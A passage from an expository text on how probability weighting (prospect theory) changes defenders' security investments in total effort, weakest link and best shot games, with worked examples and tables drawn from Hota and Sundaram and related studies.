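Above the threshold, she spends until the slope of the curve has fallen to the cost ratio. The slope generally equals the cost ratio at two attack probabilities, V below 1/*e* and X above it. At a cost ratio of 0.9, V is about 0.08 and X about 0.8. She starts with no protection and an attack probability of 1, gains more than she spends until the probability falls to X, and then stops. V is the worst place to stop, as the table suggests, because her total is highest there (about £100.30). If she were already at V, every further pound would be worth spending. A lone defender has no reason to be there, but in a group the others' spending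 may already have brought the risk down that far.

If the cost ratio is below α, the slope is above the cost ratio everywhere, so V and X do not exist and every pound is worth spending. If the cost ratio is between 0.6 and 0.83, X exists, and a defender who looked only at the next pound would stop there. Hota and Sundaram's player compares all her options and sees that spending the full amount is better.

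At a cost ratio of 1.2, full protection costs £120, and a defender who does not weight probabilities would spend nothing. The weighting defender spends about £13 on an investment of 0.11, which leaves an attack probability of 0.89. She always buys a little protection, however expensive it becomes, because the weighting curve is so steep near certainty that a small first reduction in the probability of loss is always worth its price.

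| α | Threshold | Investment at *b/L* = 0.9 | at *b/L* = 1.2 | at *b/L* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unweighted) | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.094 | 0.009 |
| 0.6 | 0.83 | 0.205 | 0.112 | 0.037 |
| 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.044 |

A defender who does not weight probabilities switches from full protection to none as the cost ratio passes 1. With an α of 0.6, the defender drops from full protection to an investment of about 0.24 at a cost ratio of 0.83, then cuts back gradually as the ratio rises. A stronger distortion lowers this threshold but does not consistently raise or lower investment above it. At a cost ratio of 1.2, the defender with an α of 0.6 invests more than those with the next higher and next lower α in the table, while at a ratio of 2 the most distorted defender invests the most.

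Whether weighting leaves a lone defender safer or more exposed depends on the price of protection. At the cost ratio of 0.3 used for the unweighted players, it makes no difference, since she also invests fully. Between 0.83 and 1, it leaves her with a risk of roughly 76 to 84 per cent that an unweighted defender would have removed. Above 1, it makes her slightly safer than an unweighted defender, but the extra protection costs more than it is worth. The waste is greatest just above the 0.83 threshold, at about £13. When full protection costs £90, her true expected total is £98 instead of £90, and at £120 the waste is only about £2.

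The lone defender's choice also matters for groups under weakest link and best shot, where one player's investment settles the level of security.

### Do people who learn from experience weight risks this way?

Tversky and Kahneman's students read the odds on a screen, but few people learn the odds of a burglary or a computer virus that way. In 2004, Ralph Hertwig and colleagues compared people who read a description of each gamble with people who learned about it by repeatedly sampling its outcomes. Those who read the odds chose as though they overweighted rare events, while those who sampled chose as though they underweighted them. In an online exercise from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, readers fit the weighting curve to each group separately by adjusting its bend and height.

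Part of the reason is that small samples often contain no rare events. A household with a 5 per cent chance of being burgled each year has a 60 per cent chance of seeing no burglary in ten years. Most such households will therefore underestimate the risk. Those that are burgled will overestimate it, since one burglary in ten years suggests a risk of 10 per cent.

Prelec's formula can describe underweighting of rare events if α is above 1, although his assumptions do not allow such values. With an α of 1.4, chosen only for illustration, a 5 per cent risk gets a weight of about 1 per cent, and the slope of the curve is close to zero at both ends. At a cost ratio of 0.3, a lone defender with this α leaves about 4 per cent of the risk, while one with an α of 0.6 removes all of it. At a cost ratio of 0.9, the defender with an α of 1.4 invests 0.88, compared with 0.2 for the other. She never protects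 herself completely, because she gives almost no weight to the last small part of the risk.

The objection therefore limits the theory, most of all where the theory predicts complete protection. The standard curve suits a defender who works from stated estimates, such as a company that has paid for a risk assessment, much better than it suits a home user who judges by her own uneventful past. Many defenders have both kinds of information, and neither curve alone describes them.

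### How much do people differ?

Estimates of α differ greatly between people and between studies. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) collected 812 estimates from 166 papers. On average, people were less sensitive to changes in probability away from the ends of the scale, as the theory predicts. The best predictors of the differences between studies were details of the experiment and the method of measurement, which casts doubt on treating α as a fixed trait that a person brings to every decision.

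Answers also vary within one person. When Tversky and Kahneman asked the same students about the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55. The three students who departed from the usual pattern all mostly gambled when they faced a small chance of a loss, so as defenders they would tend to leave small risks alone.

For a single defender, differences in α change the size of the effect but not its direction. Any value below 1 gives a threshold below 1, a sharp drop in spending at that threshold and a small investment above it. Predicting a particular person's spending requires a more precise estimate of α. At a cost ratio of 0.9, a defender with an α of 0.8 spends £90 and one with an α of 0.6 spends about £18, but a single laboratory session could easily fail to tell them apart.

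### Can lottery results carry over to attacks?

Attacks, unlike lotteries, usually do not have exact odds. Kahneman and Tversky noted in *Prospect Theory* that earlier work on ambiguous bets implied lower decision weights when probabilities are vague. If vagueness reduced every weight short of certainty by 10 per cent, the smallest value of *w*(*x*)/*x* would also fall by 10 per cent, and the lone defender would stop buying full protection at a cost ratio of about 0.75 instead of 0.83. Vagueness would therefore add to the effect of probability weighting, which already makes her less willing to protect herself fully.

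Laboratory evidence is also weak for extreme probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman thought their formula a reasonable approximation for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, and warned that people may either greatly overweight a very small probability or ignore it. The threshold depends on the curve near *z*, which is about 0.76, or 0.83 on their own curve for losses, and both values are inside that range. The claim that a defender always buys some protection, however expensive, depends on the curve's steepness just below certainty, where there is much less evidence. At a cost ratio of 2, for example, the predicted attack probability is 0.96. If people ignore very small risks, a defender might also stop at a 1 per cent risk instead of zero. That is a small change for one person, but in a large group each player changes the risk by only about one percentage point, and the group's behaviour near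 zero depends heavily on how much weight people give to one point.

Another worry is that participants in laboratory experiments have little at stake. Tversky and Kahneman paid students a flat $25 whatever they chose. They defended this by citing a study by Colin Camerer with several hundred participants, in which people who played the gambles for real gave essentially the same answers as people who did not. His study answers the concern about hypothetical choices better than the concern about low stakes, since a real breach can cost far more than any prize in such an experiment. Later experimenters have looked for probability weighting in security tasks.

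*Prospect Theory in Betweenness Form for Binary Lotteries* (2025) disputes the explanation itself. It reanalyses the data of one of the field's founding papers and concludes that they contain no evidence of probability weighting. It proposes a model based on betweenness, the principle that a random mixture of two gambles should be no better than the better of them and no worse than the worse. This model fits the data slightly better than prospect theory, but for gambles with two outcomes its predictions are nearly indistinguishable from one of the usual weighting curves. A single defender faces a gamble of this kind, because the attack either succeeds or fails. If the alternative is correct, *w*(*x*) misdescribes her thinking, and psychologists would need another account of choices with three or more outcomes. However, her willingness to pay for a lower risk and the amount she spends would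 still follow much the same curve.

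## Total effort games with weighted probabilities

A lone defender can move the attack probability anywhere between 0 and 1, but under total effort a member of a group can change it by at most 1/*N*, whatever the others invest. Hota and Sundaram analysed total effort games in which every player weights probabilities with Prelec's curve. They start with identical players, and the attack probability follows the straight-line formula. In the running example, where full protection costs £30 and a successful attack costs £100, players who do not weight probabilities protect themselves fully in groups of up to three and not at all in larger groups.

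### The gain from investing a little more

If a player raises her investment slightly, the attack probability falls by 1/*N* of that amount. Her weighted loss falls by *L* times the slope of the weighting curve times the change in probability. Her net gain per unit of investment is therefore

(*L*/*N*) *w*′(*x*) − *b*

and it is positive whenever the slope, *w*′(*x*), is greater than *Nb/L*. For an unweighted player the slope is always 1, so the others' choices make no difference to her. For a weighting player the slope depends on the attack probability, which depends on what everyone else has spent.

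The slope is never less than α, so if α is greater than *Nb/L*, extra investment is always worthwhile and the only equilibrium is for everyone to invest fully. This range is narrower than the one for unweighted players, who invest fully whenever *Nb/L* is below 1. In the example, *Nb/L* is 0.6, so two players with an α of 0.8 are certain to invest fully, while two players with an α of 0.4 may not.

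If α is less than *Nb/L*, the slope equals *Nb/L* at two attack probabilities, V below 1/*e* and X above it. They solve the same equation as for the lone defender, with *Nb/L* in place of *b/L*. Extra investment pays only when the attack probability is below V or above X.

### Why the group can settle at X but not at V

Suppose three players each have an α of 0.8, *Nb/L* is 0.9, V is about 0.137 and X is about 0.691. The table shows one player's perceived total cost. The attack probability is X if each player invests 0.309, and V if each invests 0.863.

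| Each of the other two invests | She invests 0 | She invests the same as they do | She invests 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.309 | £73.41 | £72.98 | £74.25 |
| 0.863 | £41.34 | £43.57 | £43.40 |
| 1 | £34.02 | £30.00 | £30.00 |

At X, matching the others' investment minimizes her total cost. If she invests less, the attack probability rises into the steep part of the curve near certainty, where each cut adds more to her weighted loss than it saves. If she invests more, the probability falls into the flat middle of the curve, where the extra investment costs more than it takes off her weighted loss. X is therefore an equilibrium.

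At V, matching the others costs her more than investing fully or investing nothing. The curve gets steeper if she invests a little more, which makes further investment more worthwhile, and flatter if she invests a little less, which makes further cuts more attractive. Hota and Sundaram's proof rules out V by comparing it only with full investment, but in this example investing nothing would be even better for her.

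Other attack probabilities between 0 and 1 cannot occur in equilibrium either. Above X, anyone investing less than 1 gains by investing more. Between V and X, anyone who is investing gains by cutting back. Below V, anyone investing less than 1 gains by investing more, so the only possibility left is that everyone invests 1. The game also has no equilibrium in which nobody invests, because a defender always gains by making the first small investment, as a lone defender does.

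The argument for X assumes the gap between V and X is larger than 1/*N*, so no player can move the probability between them alone. A lone defender can, so she skips X and buys full protection at cost ratios just above her α. The gap widens and 1/*N* shrinks as the group grows, so the condition holds in any large enough group.

X fixes the group's total investment but not how the players divide it. In the group of three, investments must add up to about 0.93. Each player could pay about £9.26, or one could pay £27.79 and the others nothing. All these divisions are equilibria with the same attack probability. However, players have only a weak incentive to stay there. In the table, a player who drops out at X is only 43p worse off by her own reckoning, so a small error in her estimate of the risk could change what she does.

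### The fully secure equilibrium

The last row of the table shows a different equilibrium for the same three players. When the other two invest fully, the third would save £30 by investing nothing, but would create a one-in-three risk of losing £100. She weighs that risk at £34.02, so she invests fully too. In general, full investment by everyone is an equilibrium if *w*(1/*N*) is greater than *b/L*. Partial cuts do not help her, because her cost rises at first and falls only once she has cut enough to push the probability past V.

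Hota and Sundaram give two alternative conditions for a fully secure equilibrium, that V is at least 1/*N* or that *w*(1/*N*) exceeds *b/L*. The second condition covers both cases because the first implies it. If V is at least 1/*N*, the slope of *w* exceeds *Nb/L* at nearly every probability a player can reach, so *w*(1/*N*) must exceed *b/L*.

Overweighting small risks can therefore protect groups that unweighted players would leave undefended. In a group of four, for example, a player with an α of 0.4 treats a 25 per cent risk as 32 per cent, so she pays £30 to avoid it if the others have paid. The effect is much larger when protection is cheap. If full protection cost £10, full investment would be an equilibrium for up to ten unweighted players, 17 with an α of 0.8, 55 with 0.6, and more than 3,000 with 0.4.

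Hota and Sundaram suggest that knowing when a fully secure equilibrium exists could help in designing incentives. Five players with an α of 0.4 do not quite reach one, because they treat a 20 per cent risk as 29.8 per cent and protection costs 30 per cent of the loss. A subsidy of £1 each would create the equilibrium.

This equilibrium is fragile, so players may not reach it. Suppose that three players have an α of 0.4 and that two of them fall very slightly short of full investment. If the third invests fully, the attack probability is still one in a thousand, which she weights as 11.5 per cent. Investing £30 would cut her weighted loss from about £35.40 to £11.50, a saving of only about £24, so she invests nothing. The attack probability is now about a third, so a second player also gains by investing nothing, and the remaining one cuts her investment to 0.42. The group ends up at X, with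 an attack probability of 0.859.

With this α, the equilibrium fails if the remaining risk to a player exceeds about one in two million. With an α of 0.8, it holds for a remaining risk of up to about 2.8 per cent. Players who distort probabilities more will keep contributing in larger groups, but only if doing so makes them completely safe. Few real defences offer complete safety, and the evidence on how people weight such tiny risks is poor. The interior equilibrium is the safer prediction for groups with strong weighting.

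### When stronger weighting helps and when it harms

In their example, Hota and Sundaram compare players with an α of 0.4 to players with an α of 0.8, at a cost ratio of 0.3. They place six defenders in a network where each one's risk depends on her own investment and those of two others in the first case, and four others in the second. In a total effort game, this gives the same attack probabilities as groups of three and five. The table adds other group sizes and an α of 0.6, and shows the attack probability at the interior equilibrium.

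| Players | *Nb/L* | Unweighted | α = 0.8 | α = 0.6 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.691 | 0.795 | 0.859 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1 | 0.906 | 0.888 | 0.907 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.964 | 0.930 | 0.933 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.976 |

The players with the most distorted view of risk are the least safe in the group of three but the safest in the group of ten.

This happens because a stronger distortion makes the weighting curve flatter in the middle and steeper near certainty. Hota and Sundaram prove that for any two values of α, the slopes of the two curves cross exactly once above 1/*e*. For 0.4 and 0.8 they cross at an attack probability of about 0.907, where both slopes are about 1.2. Below that probability, a player with an α of 0.8 sees a larger benefit from each pound and invests more, while above it the player with an α of 0.4 does.

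Whether a group is above or below the crossing depends on *Nb/L*. A group of four is almost at the crossing, so its attack probability is nearly the same for both values of α. Each pair of α values has its own crossing, which is why an α of 0.6 gives the safest result of the three in groups of four and five.

Whether a group counts as small or large therefore depends on the price of protection. If full protection cost £1 instead of £30, the crossing for 0.4 and 0.8 would come at about 120 players. The comparison with unweighted players reverses at an *Nb/L* of 1. Below 1, unweighted players protect themselves completely, so weighting can only reduce protection. Above 1, unweighted players buy no protection, while weighting players still buy some.

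With an α of 0.4, five players together spend only about £10 of the £150 that the planner would have them spend, and ten players spend only about £7 of £300. Hota and Sundaram show that under the three best-known weighting curves, the total investment needed to reach X falls as the group grows, so each new member lowers the group's total spending.

The benefit in large groups also depends on the least certain part of the weighting curve. The attack probabilities for groups of five and ten are close to or above 0.95, the upper limit of the range in which Tversky and Kahneman trusted their formula. The harm in groups of three depends on the middle of the curve, where the evidence is much better.

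### Players who differ

Hota and Sundaram also allow each player to have her own α, cost and loss. Each player then has her own X, and she invests more when the attack probability is above it and less when it is below.

The player with the lowest target attack probability keeps investing until the probability falls to that target or she has invested the maximum of 1. The player with the next lowest target contributes only if the probability is still above his own target. In a large enough group, this process leads to a single equilibrium attack probability. If two players share the lowest target, they can split the investment in different ways, but the probability stays the same.

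Suppose that only one member of a group of five has an α of 0.4 and the other four are unweighted. Her target is 0.933, which she can reach alone by investing 0.34, and the other four invest nothing. The group is exactly as safe as it would be if all five had an α of 0.4, but she pays the whole £10. Compared with the £100 each member would lose if nobody invested, her misjudgement of risk raises her own true expected cost to about £103 and lowers the others' to about £93.

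A player's target depends on her costs as well as her α. If one of the unweighted players were replaced by someone with an α of 0.8 who could buy full protection for £25, her target would be about 0.921. She would provide all the effort, and the player with an α of 0.4 would stop investing. This resembles Varian's result that under total effort the player with the highest benefit-cost ratio provides all the effort, except that here who provides it also depends on how players weigh risk.

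The group must be large to rule out the fully secure equilibrium. In a large enough group, each player would drop out even if everyone else invested fully. In a group of three with α values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.8, all three would stay in, so the group could end up fully secure. It could also end up at an attack probability of 0.691, which the player with an α of 0.8 can reach alone by investing about 0.93.

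### The planner's choice

Hota and Sundaram's planner chooses everyone's investment to minimize the sum of the players' costs as the players weigh them. For identical players, this total is *N* times the sum of *L* *w*(*x*) and *b* times the average investment. The number of players, *N*, multiplies the whole expression, so it does not affect the best average, which is what a lone defender would invest.

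At a cost ratio of 0.3, both this planner and one who used true probabilities would choose full protection for every group in the table. Their choices differ when protection is expensive. Suppose full protection costs £90 per player and five players each have an α of 0.6. The weighting planner would set everyone's investment at about 0.2, leaving an attack probability of about 0.8. The group's true expected cost would be about £490, compared with £450 under full protection.

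*Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs*, a later paper by Hota, Sundaram and four colleagues, measures inefficiency differently, using the Price of Behavioral Anarchy. This is the true expected cost of the worst equilibrium divided by the true expected cost under a planner who does not weight probabilities, so it reflects the damage from both selfish choices and misjudged risk. Players in that paper have fixed budgets, so the costs include only losses. The ratio also works for total effort games if the costs include what players spend on protection.

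| | Unweighted | α = 0.8 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three players | 1.0 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Five players | 3.3 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

With three players, all the waste comes from probability weighting. With five, nearly all of it comes from free riding, and weighting reduces it very slightly.

### Should welfare use weighted or true probabilities?

The choice between true and weighted probabilities can change which group looks better off. At the interior equilibrium for three players, each player's true expected cost is about £90 with an α of 0.4 and £78 with an α of 0.8. With weighted probabilities, the costs are £67 and £73. The group with an α of 0.4 has more burglaries but appears better off because its members give less weight to a burglary risk of 86 per cent.

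One argument for true probabilities is that weighting is a mistake that harms the person who makes it. Beissner, Boonen and Ghossoub (2026), in *Betting Under Common Beliefs*, call it an "internality", a harm people do to themselves by failing to pursue their own interests. They study a market in which one person weights probabilities and everyone else takes them at face value. Their planner pays for statistical or financial education that moves that person's weighting curve closer to a straight line.

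The evidence that probability weighting is a mistake is disputed. Oprea (2024), in *Decisions Under Risk are Decisions Under Complexity*, asked people to value certain payments split up to look like lotteries. Their valuations followed much the same pattern as with real lotteries, although there was no risk. He concluded that much of the pattern comes from mistakes people make when a choice is complex. *Decisions under risk are decisions under complexity comment* reanalyses his data and attributes the result to a confusing design, since the match between the two tasks came from the 75 per cent of participants who got comprehension questions wrong. Wakker (2025) argues that the data support probability weighting and also show it to be irrational.

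Even if probability weighting is a mistake, correcting it may not help. *Second-best probability weighting* (Herold and Netzer, 2023) starts from prospect theory's value function, which makes people undervalue large gains and losses compared with small ones. In gambles that nearly break even, a large payoff usually has a small probability. Someone who overweights small probabilities therefore partly makes up for undervaluing large payoffs, and correcting only the probabilities could make her decisions worse.

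Something similar happens between the players in a security game. If education raised everyone's α from 0.4 to 0.8, each member of a group of three at the interior equilibrium would save about £12 in true expected cost, while each member of a group of five would lose about £2. Correcting the weighting completely would make the group of three fully secure and leave the group of five with no protection. In the larger group, overestimating the value of a small investment offsets a little of the free riding. A planner educating such a group would also need to deal with the free riding, for instance with Varian's fines.

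Sugden (2022) raises a more basic objection, arguing that the ideas of a "true preference" and a "bias" that hides it have no empirical basis. If he is right, a planner cannot claim that unweighted costs reflect what the players really want. But true probabilities are still the right basis for estimating the number of successful attacks and the money they cost, which a planner needs to compare one group's security with another's. Weighted costs are better for predicting whether the players will accept a policy, since they reflect how the players will judge it.

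### Does weighting make the equilibria smoother?

Hota and Sundaram emphasise that as the group grows, the attack probability jumps from 0 to 1 if players don't weight probabilities, but rises gradually towards 1 if they do. The table of attack probabilities supports this for groups above the jump. With an α of 0.4, the probability rises from 0.859 to 0.907, 0.933 and 0.976 as the group grows from three to ten.

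Weighting does not remove every jump, however. X exists only when *Nb/L* is above α, and it starts at 1/*e*. In a large group with an α of 0.8, the interior equilibrium therefore appears at an attack probability of about 0.37 as *Nb/L* passes 0.8, and rises to 0.69 when *Nb/L* is 0.9 and 0.80 when it is 1. A fully secure group could move suddenly to one of these levels if its members lost confidence in each other.

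Probability weighting can also make a player's best investment jump when the others' investments change slightly. Without weighting, her best investment is the same whatever the others do. In a group of three with an α of 0.8, she does best to invest nothing if the other two invest 0.95 each, but to invest 1 if they invest 0.97 each.

The jump from 0 to 1 comes partly from the straight-line formula, under which each unit of investment removes the same amount of risk. Varian's unweighted players face diminishing returns, and their system is safe two thirds of the time. In *How damaging is zero-sum thinking to an agent's interests* (2026), two unweighted defenders each choose the chance that their protective measure works, and the system is safe if either measure does. The cost of a measure rises with the square of that chance. If a safe system is worth £100 to each defender and a measure certain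 to work would cost £75, each chooses a chance of 0.4, and the system is safe 64 per cent of the time.

Total effort games with many players can behave in the same way. *A Tale of Two Mechanisms* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2015) studies players who do not weight probabilities and whose risk falls exponentially with a weighted sum of everyone's investments. Suppose the attack probability is exp(−5*s*), where *s* is now the average investment and the 5 is arbitrary. An unweighted player stops investing when the attack probability falls to *Nb*/(5*L*). At a cost ratio of 0.3, this is 0.06 times the number of players.

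| Players | Straight line, unweighted | Straight line, α = 0.4 | Exponential, unweighted | Exponential, α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.859 | 0.180 | 0.443 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.933 | 0.300 | 0.625 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.976 | 0.600 | 0.812 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.991 | 1 | 0.918 |

With the exponential formula, the attack probability rises gradually for unweighted players too, and they stop investing altogether only when the group reaches 17.

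The exponential formula also removes the second equilibrium. *Behavioral and Game-Theoretic Security Investments in Interdependent Systems Modeled by Attack Graphs* proves that when investment lowers the risk exponentially, a weighting defender's cost curve is convex, so it has no peak like the one at V. No finite investment brings the risk to zero, so nobody invests extra to remove the last of it. The fully secure equilibrium therefore depends on both the straight-line formula and the overweighting of small risks.

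The reversal with group size also occurs without a linear function. In the exponential game, players with an α of 0.4 are less safe than unweighted players in groups of up to 14, and safer in groups of 15 or more.

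## Weakest link and best shot games with weighted probabilities

Under weakest link and best shot, one player can move the attack probability as far as a lone defender can, but only in one direction. A weakest-link player can lower the group's security to zero by cutting her own investment, but cannot raise it above the lowest investment among the others. A best-shot player can raise security to full protection, but cannot lower it below the highest investment among the others.

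Hota and Sundaram base their results for both games on the choice of a single defender. With an α of 0.6, that defender buys full protection if the cost ratio, *b/L*, is below about 0.83. Above that, she invests only up to X, beyond which spending more isn't worthwhile. A weakest-link player makes the same choice but invests no more than the lowest investment among the other players. A best-shot player can also invest nothing and rely on the highest investment among the others.

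### Why everyone invests the same under weakest link

As in the unweighted game, everyone invests the same amount in equilibrium, because spending more than the lowest player leaves the attack probability unchanged. The weighted probability is then unchanged too, so the result holds for any α, even when α differs between players.

Not every common level of investment is an equilibrium. Nobody gains by investing more than the others, so a common level is an equilibrium if nobody gains by investing less. This holds if a lone defender who could invest at most that amount would invest all of it.

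Suppose full protection costs £90, a successful attack costs £100, and every player has an α of 0.6. Alone, each would invest about 0.205. If the others all invest 0.1, a player does best to match them, which brings her total weighted cost to £86.20, compared with £100 if she invests nothing. If the others all invest 0.5, matching them would bring her total to £89.80, but cutting back to 0.205 lowers it to £84.60. The equilibria are therefore the common investments from 0 to about 0.205. In all of them the attack probability is at least about 80 per cent, while players who don't weight probabilities could settle at any common investment under the same costs, including full protection.

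When the cost is £120, weighting can improve security slightly. Players who don't weight probabilities invest nothing, because matching the others' investment costs more than it saves. Players with an α of 0.6 can sustain any common investment up to 0.11, which reduces the attack probability to 89 per cent at best. As with a lone defender, the extra safety costs slightly more than it is worth.

### The missing middle

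At a cost of £70, a lone defender with an α of 0.6 buys full protection, so full investment by everyone is an equilibrium. Low levels of investment are also equilibria, as before, but the levels in between are not. The table shows one player's total cost, calculated with her weighted probabilities.

| Everyone invests | Attack probability | Her total if she matches | Her lowest total if she invests less | Equilibrium? |
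|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | £70.00 | £79.20 | Yes |
| 0.98 | 0.02 | £78.96 | £79.20 | Yes |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | £79.87 | £79.20 | No |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | £82.22 | £79.20 | No |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | £79.82 | £79.20 | No |
| 0.35 | 0.65 | £79.20 | Higher than if she matches | Yes |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | £80.59 | Higher than if she matches | Yes |
| 0 | 1 | £100.00 | Cannot invest less | Yes |

The £79.20 in the first five rows is her total if she cuts her investment to about 0.36, which raises the attack probability to X, or 64 per cent. The secure range ends at an attack probability of exactly 2.2 per cent. Equilibria therefore have attack probabilities either below about 2 per cent or above about 64 per cent.

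The gap comes from the shape of the weighting curve. Each percentage point of risk that a player accepts saves her 70p. If the group is completely safe, the first two points of risk feel like ten, so she stays there. If the group is at 50 per cent, she is on the flat part of the curve, where an extra point feels like much less than one, and she keeps cutting her spending until the risk reaches 64 per cent. Beyond that, the curve is steep again, and further cuts cost her more than they save.

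Between 2 and 16 per cent, a small cut leaves her worse off, although a large one would benefit her. At 10 per cent, accepting one more point of risk would add about 82p to her weighted loss and save only 70p, but going to 64 per cent would lower her total by £3. A group whose members considered only small adjustments could therefore stay at 10 per cent, but Hota and Sundaram's players compare all their options and so would move away from it. The first version of their paper describes the secure equilibria as having attack probabilities below 1/*e*, or 37 per cent, which is true but much looser than the exact limit.

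The gap depends on the cost ratio, as the next table shows for an α of 0.6.

| *b/L* | Equilibrium attack probabilities, unweighted | Equilibrium attack probabilities, α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 100% |
| 0.65 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 7.7%, or 56 to 100% |
| 0.70 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 2.2%, or 64 to 100% |
| 0.75 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 0.4%, or 70 to 100% |
| 0.80 | 0 to 100% | 0 to 0.01%, or 74 to 100% |
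| 0.90 | 0 to 100% | 80 to 100% |
| 1.20 | 100% | 89 to 100% |

If the cost ratio is below α, as in the running example, where protection costs £30, the curve is steep enough everywhere that cutting protection is never worthwhile, and weighting changes nothing. Once the ratio passes α, a gap opens around 37 per cent and widens in both directions as the ratio rises. When the ratio reaches 0.83, the secure range disappears.

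The gap is wider when players distort probabilities more strongly. At a cost ratio of 0.7, there is no gap when α is 0.8. When α is 0.4, the high range starts at about 80 per cent and the secure range ends below one in a hundred trillion, so in practice the group is either perfectly safe or badly exposed.

The upper edge of the gap depends on how people weight probabilities between about 55 and 80 per cent, which experimenters have measured well, but the lower edge depends on how people weight tiny probabilities, for which the evidence is weak.

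### One weighting player is enough to cause harm

Hota and Sundaram assume identical players in this game, but the argument extends to players who differ. Everyone still invests the same amount, and a common level is an equilibrium only if no player wants to go below it. The player most inclined to invest less therefore determines the highest equilibrium level, much as the player with the lowest benefit-cost ratio does in Varian's version.

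Suppose that a group of ten has nine players who do not weight probabilities and one who does, with an α of 0.6. At a cost of £90, the nine would accept full protection, but the tenth will not invest more than 0.205, so the attack probability is at least about 80 per cent, the same as if all ten weighted probabilities. If the cost is £120 and the proportions are reversed, the nine players who weight probabilities would accept a common investment of 0.11, but the one who does not invests nothing, so nobody else does either.

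A single player who weights probabilities can do as much harm as if everyone did, but weighting helps only if every player does it. Under total effort, by contrast, one weighting player among unweighted ones could provide as much safety as a whole group of weighting players.

### Which level would the players reach?

If the players could discuss it, they would agree on the equilibrium that is best by their own weighted probabilities. In that equilibrium, each player invests as much as a lone defender would, which is full protection at a cost of £70 and 0.205 at a cost of £90. Hota and Sundaram point out that a planner who used the players' weights would choose the same level. Players who move in turn would also reach it because, as Varian argued, the first player can expect the others to match her.

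Players who move at the same time have to guess what the others will do, and Grossklags and colleagues argued that a slight suspicion that someone will drop out can stop a large group from investing. Weighting makes the fully secure equilibrium more vulnerable to such doubts. Suppose, as before, that each of the other players has a 1 per cent chance of investing nothing and otherwise invests fully. The table shows the largest group in which a player would still invest fully.

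| Cost of full protection | Unweighted | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| £30 | 120 players | 75 players |
| £70 | 36 players | 2 players |

In a group of three where full investment costs £70, there is a 2 per cent chance that one of the other two players will invest nothing. The third player treats it as a 10 per cent chance. Her total cost would then be about £80.30 with full investment and £79.70 with an investment of 0.35, so she cuts back. Much of the value of full investment to her was that it removed the last few percentage points of risk, which it can no longer do.

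However, doubt does not reduce a weighting player's investment to zero. At a cost of £30, an unweighted player in a group of 121 invests nothing, while one with an α of 0.6 still invests a little over half. The weighting player will pay for even a small chance of preventing a loss that is otherwise nearly certain.

In *An experimental study of costly coordination*, Goeree and Holt (2005) tested a rule for predicting which equilibrium players reach. Their game has the same structure as weakest link, but without risk. Each player earns the lowest effort in the group minus the cost of her own effort. The rule predicts the equilibrium that maximizes a potential function, a single formula for the whole group that changes by exactly as much as a player's payoff whenever that player alone changes her effort.

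In a weakest-link security game whose players do not weight probabilities, the potential is −*Lx* minus the sum of everyone's payments. If all players invest *s*, this equals *s*(*L* − *Nb*) − *L*, which is largest at full investment if *Nb/L* is below 1 and at zero investment if it is above 1. At a cost of £30, the rule predicts full protection for groups of up to three and none for larger groups. The threshold is the same as under total effort, but in a weakest-link game every common investment level is an equilibrium whether *Nb/L* is above or below 1.

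Goeree and Holt did not consider weighted probabilities, but the formula still works if *w*(*x*) replaces *x*. The group then behaves like one defender facing a cost ratio of *Nb/L*. With an α of 0.6 and a cost of £30, the rule predicts full protection for two players. For larger groups, it predicts the same attack probabilities as at the interior equilibria of the total effort games. Weighting therefore hurts a group of three and slightly helps larger ones, as it does under total effort.

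Experiments support the rule in the cases they test. In Goeree and Holt's two-player game, students at the University of Virginia chose efforts between 110 and 170. A unit of effort cost a quarter of a penny in some sessions and three-quarters of a penny in others. The set of equilibria is the same at both costs, and average efforts started near the middle of the range in both cases. By the fifth of ten rounds, however, students facing the higher cost were clearly choosing lower efforts.

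Goeree and Holt also apply the rule to an earlier experiment by John Van Huyck and colleagues, with groups of 14 to 16 players. When effort was free, 96 per cent of players chose the highest effort by the last round. When a unit of effort cost half what it could earn, so that the equivalent of *Nb/L* was about seven, more than three-quarters chose the lowest.

The experiments show that cost and group size matter in weakest-link games, but neither involved a risky loss, so they did not test the effect of weighting. Theorists also disagree about why people settle on the effort levels they do. Asheim and Yoo (2007) found that incomplete information alone cannot explain the pattern in the limit where the incompleteness vanishes. Low protection is the safer prediction for a large group that cannot communicate, with or without weighting.

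### Best shot: one player pays, but pays less

As in the unweighted game, at most one player invests in a best shot equilibrium, because a second player's investment would add nothing. The investor faces the same choice as a lone defender and invests the same amount. The others get her protection for free and would not want to outspend her, because even she, who has to pay for it, would not gain by buying more.

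Weighting therefore doesn't change the pattern of free riding, only the amount the payer invests. The table compares groups of five in which each member faces a loss of £100, with costs calculated using true probabilities.

| Cost of full protection | Players | The payer invests | Attack probability | Combined expected cost, to the nearest £10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £90 | Unweighted | 1 | 0 | £90 |
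| £90 | α = 0.6 | 0.205 | 0.795 | £420 |
| £120 | Unweighted | 0 | 1 | £500 |
| £120 | α = 0.6 | 0.112 | 0.888 | £460 |

At a cost of £90, the player who weights probabilities saves about £72 by stopping early, but each of the five players then faces an 80 per cent risk that full protection would have removed. At £120, she pays about £13.40 and lowers each player's expected loss by £11.20. The group gains about £42 overall, but she loses about £2 when her expected loss is calculated with unweighted probabilities.

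Hota and Sundaram state in their first version that the planner's choice coincides with the equilibrium in best shot games. This is true while the player who invests buys full protection, but not when the cost ratio is above 0.83. The planner adds up the losses of all five players, so at a cost of £90 she faces the same choice as a lone defender with a cost ratio of 0.18, and she has one player invest fully. Even a planner who used the players' own weights would do so until full protection cost about £415.

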